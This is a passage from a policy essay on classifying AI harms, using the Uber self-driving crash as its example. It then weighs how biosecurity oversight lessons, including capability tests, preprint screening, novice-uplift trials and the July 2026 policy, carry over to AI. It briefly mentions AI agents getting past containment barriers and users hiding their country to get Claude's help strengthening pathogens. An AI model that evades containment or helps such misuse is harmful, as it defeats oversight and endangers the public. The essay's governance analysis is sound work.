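| Competency | Did the system succeed at something harmful, or fail? | It failed |
| Entity | Did people or AI cause it? | Both |
| Polarity | Did it come from one agent or from several interacting? | One car, though several companies were competing |
| Linearity | Did it follow a direct path, or come from feedback and complex interactions? | A mostly direct path |
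| Reach | Did it harm outsiders? | Yes, a pedestrian |
| Order | Was it a direct effect or a later consequence of one? | Direct |

Chin matches measures to the answers. If the harm is unintentional, the measures are better accountability and analysis of what caused the failure. If it affects outsiders, they include assessing the system's wider effects, which could have made Uber consider pedestrians as well as the quality of the ride. The seven dimensions would therefore give an official more ideas for measures than the word "accident" would.

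The official would also have more to argue about. Six of the dimensions have two answers and one has three, which makes 192 combinations. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and some of the answers are too. For example, Chin classifies attacks with biological weapons as mostly harming people involved in the activity, although most victims would surely be people who were not involved. The intent dimension still has only two answers, so it does not separate a careless company from an unlucky one.

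Chin's other method may be more useful here. It maps the path from a source of danger to the harm, and looks for a measure that could interrupt each step. A simple version for the Uber crash has four steps:

1. Competition and the threat of closure reward a smooth ride. A regulator could require every company to keep emergency braking on.
2. Engineers switch off the brake. The company could require approval from a safety team that does not report to the head of the unit.
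3. The safety driver stops watching the road. The company could put a second person in the car, or use a camera that detects inattention.
4. The car reaches the pedestrian at full speed. The company could limit its speed until the software recognises people outside crossings.

Any one of these measures might have saved the woman's life, and the official does not have to decide which step was the real cause. The method can miss paths that nobody has imagined, and Chin does not estimate how likely each path is. But it does address Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main complaint about misuse and accident, which was that these categories consider only the last step.

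#### What each scheme would lead an official to do

The table compares the advice an official could draw from each approach.

| Approach | Uber crash | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and accident | Accident | Improve the software and train the engineers |
| DeepMind's four areas | Mistake, with structural causes | Use standard safety engineering |
| Degrees of legal fault | Negligence or recklessness | Find out what Uber knew, and make it pay if it was at fault |
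| AI Risk Repository | Unintentional, with unclear cause and timing | Compare it with similar risks |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference | Improve risk assessment, or penalise managers |
| Four sources of risk | AI race and organisational risk | Regulate the industry and improve safety management |
| Kilian | Dangerous social conditions | Change what competition rewards |
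| Chin | A profile on seven dimensions, and a path to harm | Add a safeguard at several steps |

An official can get most of these benefits without adopting a whole new scheme. After calling the crash an accident, the official can ask whether Uber should have foreseen it and whether a competitor under the same pressure would have done the same thing. If Uber should have foreseen it, there is a case for making the company pay. If competitors would have done the same, there is a case for a rule that covers them all. Both can be true, in which case making Uber pay for one crash will not make other companies' cars safe.

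Regulators can look into competitive pressure while companies' cars are still on the road, by inspecting which safety systems the companies have switched off, whereas a court may take years to decide what a company should have foreseen.

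## How much of biology's experience applies to general AI capabilities?

Regulators who want to prevent harm have to decide which work to examine first. Biologists have been making that decision since the 1970s, and people who write AI policy often look to them for guidance. Their experience applies to some kinds of AI much better than others. A model built to predict which mutations help a virus evade immunity raises much the same questions as a laboratory experiment on the same subject. But biosafety committees have no experience with many of the questions raised by a model that can plan a holiday, write payroll software and break into a company's network.

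### Where pathogens and AI differ

A pathogen spreads without any aims, and a filter would have been enough to keep the anthrax inside the plant at Sverdlovsk. Pathogens can evolve resistance to a drug, but only because the variants that happen to survive leave more descendants. An AI agent, however, can choose its steps, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so a barrier that stops one attempt may not stop the next.

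An AI agent under test is therefore more like an employee with a key than a virus in a cabinet. Biologists' precautions against dishonest insiders, such as restricting who may enter which room, may be a better guide to containing agents than air filters are. Biologists class these precautions as biosecurity, but with an AI agent they would mostly prevent what people call accidents.

Dangerous pathogens are also kept in a limited number of laboratories, where an inspector can count the vials. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. The closest thing in biology is a published method, which can also be copied freely and stays available permanently. The H5N1 dispute showed that biologists can do little about a dangerous method once it is ready to print, so on this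 point their experience is mostly a warning. Before release, frontier AI is easier to oversee, because few companies can afford the computing power to train the most capable models.

American biology rules mostly apply to federally funded research. A five-year ban on grants would deter a university more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which pay for their models mainly with money from investors and customers. Privately funded biology research creates the same gap on a smaller scale. The United States Government concedes in a footnote to the July 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation, and says that a working group will explore rules for privately funded work.

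In the satirical *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells the AI companies' recent containment failures as virus leaks from rival laboratories, while an imaginary member of the public grows more and more alarmed that the laboratories regulate themselves. Rasmussen points out that real virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. That is true of most university research, but a private company that studies a pathogen outside the select-agent list faces far fewer rules. The select-agent rules are the better precedent for frontier AI because they apply to everyone who holds the material, regardless of who funds the work.

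Officials can also list the biological outcomes they fear most, and the July policy lists only seven. Nobody could list every use of a general-purpose model. A partial list is still useful, and the EU's Code of Practice lists only four risks, but harms outside the list tend to get attention only after they happen. Any list for AI would also need frequent revision. The July policy calls for a review at least every four years, which would be far too slow for AI, given the large gain in hacking ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

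### Choosing what to test in biological models

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a 2025 paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *PLOS Computational Biology*, makes a strong case for borrowing from biology. AI developers had no common way to decide which dangers to test for in models that work with biological data such as genomes and protein structures. Biologists, however, had spent years working out which experiments could cause the most harm through accident or misuse. Pannu and colleagues took the outcomes of concern in the 2024 American policy and asked what a model would have to do to help someone reach each one. The table pairs some of these outcomes with the corresponding model capabilities.

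| Outcome that concerns biologists | AI ability to test for |
|---|---|
| A pathogen spreads more easily | Designing genetic changes that make it more transmissible |
| A pathogen infects new species | Designing changes that turn an animal pathogen into a human one |
| Vaccines or past infections stop protecting people | Designing variants that escape immunity |
| A toxin becomes stronger, or someone makes a new one | Designing toxic molecules or proteins |
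| Standard tests miss a pathogen | Designing sequences that work in the same way but look unfamiliar to screening software |

When the paper appeared, the only ability on its list that researchers had fully achieved and validated was designing viral variants that escape immunity. The rest were at earlier stages.

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test models for abilities like these instead of for knowledge of particular pathogens. Biologists can now move parts between organisms, so a dangerous trait may turn up in a species that isn't on any list. A list can also make officials feel safer than they are. Lists remain useful for controlling who may hold whole organisms. For AI models, Pannu and colleagues recommend standard tests, with a threshold for each and a response that developers have chosen in advance.

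Pannu and colleagues would test first for abilities that could lead to a pandemic. They acknowledge that this departs from ordinary biosafety, which focuses more on smaller and more common accidents. Their priority is reasonable when tests are expensive, but developers who never get beyond the first tests will neglect ordinary mistakes, as the AI companies' frameworks do.

Testing can also cause accidents. To find out whether a newly designed virus works, someone has to make it, so a test meant to prevent misuse could expose a laboratory worker to it. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure the same ability with something harmless. But a very harmless substitute may reveal little about the dangerous case.

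### Two arguments for caution

Sam Weiss Evans argued in a 2022 article in Issues in Science and Technology that all research is dual use. After the anthrax letters, the American government limited its concern to pathogens and to knowledge that someone could directly misapply. Evans thinks this concentrates oversight on research that officials already know might be dangerous and leaves barely any for the rest. New threats are then most likely to appear in research that nobody is watching, as one did at the drug company whose toxicity model proved good at finding poisons.

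Evans would replace much of the checking against lists with a "curiosity-based" system, in which scientists and funders keep asking what could go wrong. He also wants governments to treat oversight as an experiment by writing down their assumptions and comparing results. Some agencies have started making changes of this kind. Programme managers at DARPA, the US military's research agency, form advisory groups on dual use and ethics while still planning a programme, and a Department of Energy genome institute includes security and social science experts among its reviewers.

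If all research is dual use, though, a committee can't use the term to decide which of 500 proposals to read first. Evans accepts that lists are still essential, though of very limited use. His premise that all research is dual use may describe general-purpose AI better than biology, since most biology experiments would be hard to turn into a weapon, while almost any capable model could help someone do harm. A sensible response would be a light check on every model and a much closer one on those above a capability threshold. Capability tests have a milder form of the fault Evans finds in lists, because they reveal only the abilities someone thought to test for.

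*Governance strategies for biological AI*, a 2025 article by Lu and Lewis in *Trends in Biotechnology*, argues instead that the dual-use framing leads governments to ask how to prevent the worst harms while losing as few benefits as possible, which leaves nobody responsible for securing the benefits. Companies have little financial reason to develop new antibiotics or treatments for very rare diseases, so Lu and Lewis want public money for AI research on both, and for projects as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. They also want to reduce risks, and suggest that governments provide central testing so that small developers do not have to pay for their own.

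Funding antibiotics does not help an official decide whether a developer should release a model that can design toxins. A government can do both, so the funding adds to risk management more than it replaces it. The criticism is more relevant to how reviewers behave. A reviewer who gets the blame for an outbreak and no credit for a cure has a reason to refuse borderline projects. Requiring reviewers to state the expected benefits in writing would at least show what would be lost by refusing.

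### Screening 52,000 preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used AI to apply biology's categories to published work. They collected 52,713 papers that scientists had posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a site for biology papers that have not yet gone through peer review. They looked only at titles and abstracts and worked in three steps:

1. A keyword filter searched for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms. It kept 2,361 papers.
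2. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the 1,000 most recent of these and scored each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as making a pathogen more virulent. It did this three times.
3. Sharma and colleagues flagged every paper whose average score reached 3 on at least one criterion.

They flagged 232 papers (23%). Of these, 114 met a criterion for dual-use research of concern, 142 met one for pandemic pathogens, and 53 contained sensitive details such as production methods. Some papers belonged to more than one group.

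The 23% applies only to papers the keyword filter picked out. If the same rate held for all 2,361, about 550 papers would be flagged, or 1% of the whole collection.

A flagged paper is also not necessarily dangerous. One study that met the threshold investigated how a bat coronavirus might spread to people, which is an ordinary public health question. Sharma and colleagues did not have experts check the results on a large scale, and the scores depended heavily on which model scored the papers. GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-selected papers an average of 1.16 across all criteria, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. GPT-4.1's three readings agreed well enough to support tentative conclusions on eight of the 17 criteria, one of them only by rounding, and firm conclusions on none. Sharma and colleagues also label some criteria differently in different places. The fourth is altered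 host range in the results but enhanced transmissibility in the reliability scores, so it is unclear which judgements were consistent.

The keyword filter could drop a study of an unlisted pathogen at the first step, the same weakness that Pannu and colleagues and Evans find in lists. The method is therefore too unreliable to decide which papers scientists may publish. Sharma and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which biosafety committees run such tools to choose which submissions experts read first. A false alarm would then take up a few minutes of an expert's time instead of stopping a scientist from publishing.

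### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

Tests of a model's knowledge may not predict what a person can do with its help. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (cited in METR, 2026), but a beginner also needs steady hands and a sense of what healthy cells look like. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to find out how much AI helps beginners.

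The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus common in gene therapy. Participants got safety training but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

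The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The difference in cell growing fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Participants with AI also tended to get further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

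The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had also simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The outcomes they chose measured success, so the trial doesn't show whether AI advice makes honest beginners safer or more accident-prone.

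#### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. Researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and the RAND Corporation later reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many people in the AI group failed to assemble DNA because the models had given them bad advice.

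The original analysis counted 56 people in that group as having requested the right DNA fragments. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the laboratory work was the main obstacle. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate in the laboratory may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes.

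AI had a much larger effect when all the work took place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models often did even better working alone, which suggests the beginners were not making full use of them.

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be valuable. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a repeat found that AI made beginners five times as successful. That is a judgement, but it shows why policymakers should not treat the 2025 result as permanent. Such trials also come closer than a quiz to testing for OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which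 concerns help for people with only basic training.

### Why the July policy exempts work on computers

The July 2026 policy applies to proposals to make a dangerous pathogen designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that uses software to "design novel forms of biological agents", unless an entity of concern is involved. A federal grant can therefore pay a team to design a more transmissible virus, as long as the proposal does not include plans to make it.

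The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent accidents, because a computer file cannot infect anyone, but it makes less sense if the aim is to prevent misuse. A stranger could use a published design to make the virus with private money, which the policy does not control. The policy also counts information hazards as a possible harm to society, and a working design for a pandemic virus would be a clear example.

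There are good reasons not to ban such work. Most biological AI models pose no substantial risk, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), and many designs fail when someone tries to make them. The government also wants more AI in research, and Nextgov reports that biotechnology is a priority of its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI.

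Scientists disagree about how much the software can do. In 2026 the journal *Science* published an experiment in which an AI model trained on genomes designed working viruses that infect bacteria. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a post by a blogger with academic experience of such viruses, argues that the result is less original than it sounds. It compares the experiment to training a model on thousands of poems, including many copies of a famous one, and then prompting the model with that poem's opening line. Even if the post is right, a close variant of a dangerous human virus could still be dangerous.

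Review is an alternative to a ban, but the July policy may have weakened review. As Hanke and colleagues recount, the 2024 policy recommended voluntary review of models that directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The July policy replaced it and has no equivalent recommendation. Instead, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, but the policy does not give the group power to stop a project.

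The wording is also unclear about what scientists must declare. The policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, so a grant applicant who plans to build a computer model of virus evolution apparently still has to assess the project. But the policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research "with a biological agent", and a computer model is not a biological agent. The overdue guidance could settle this.

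The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the research. Such rules are easier to apply to grants than to chatbots, because a funding agency knows whom it is paying. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has disclosed five cases of people who concealed which country they were in when they tried to get Claude to help them strengthen a pathogen or toxin. But the exception has no effect on who gets the results. If an American team with a federal grant publishes its model's weights, people in every country can use them.

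### Review practices that AI could borrow

Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing some biological models before they are built. A review would begin if the developers could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability, or if they planned to train it on data above the lowest Biosecurity Data Level. Reviewers would assess the risks and benefits separately, combine the two assessments, and recommend proportionate safeguards, such as leaving out some data or limiting access to the model. At a university, the lead scientist would flag the project and an institutional board would help with the review. Companies would use an ethics board. The process would start as voluntary and, if it proved effective, become compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

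Reviewing a model before training suits models with one purpose. Researchers built EVEScape, for example, to predict viral mutations that escape immunity, so a reviewer could have identified the sensitive ability before training began. Most developers of biological models work at universities or other research institutions, where funders can require a review. These developers could also use help with safeguards, since fewer than 1.5% of the more than 1,100 biological models in one survey had any against misuse.

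An early review is less useful for general-purpose AI because dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone planning them. Reviewers could still check before training that the developer has a good plan for containing and testing the model. They would have to judge its abilities during training and again before release.

**Self-assessment with independent checks**, as in the July policy, could work for both kinds of AI. Developers could declare which dangerous abilities they looked for and what they found, and outsiders could repeat some of the tests. Repeating tests should be easier than in biology, because it is usually cheaper and safer to rerun a test on a model than an experiment on a virus.

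So few companies release frontier models that outsiders could check every release. Random audits would be more useful for the many training runs inside a company. If auditors examined a random quarter of the runs, they would miss a single false declaration 75% of the time, but they would miss all of five false declarations only about 24% of the time (0.75^5).

The quality of the checks depends on the checkers' independence. Members of the federal review body for biology must have no conflicts of interest, whereas AI companies hire their own outside auditors under the White House accord. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A public body could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to companies and charging the companies for the work.

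**A duty to stop and report** would suit general-purpose AI particularly well because many of its abilities are unplanned. Federally funded biologists already have this duty under the July policy. An AI developer could halt its work and notify a regulator when a model does far better than expected on a dangerous task, without first working out whether the greater danger is a criminal user or the model itself.

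AI regulators should be careful about copying the July policy's penalties for failing to recognise an unexpected danger. A developer cannot foresee every ability of a general-purpose model. If developers faced punishment for overlooking an ability, they might prefer a rule that specified exactly which tests to run, and then run no others.
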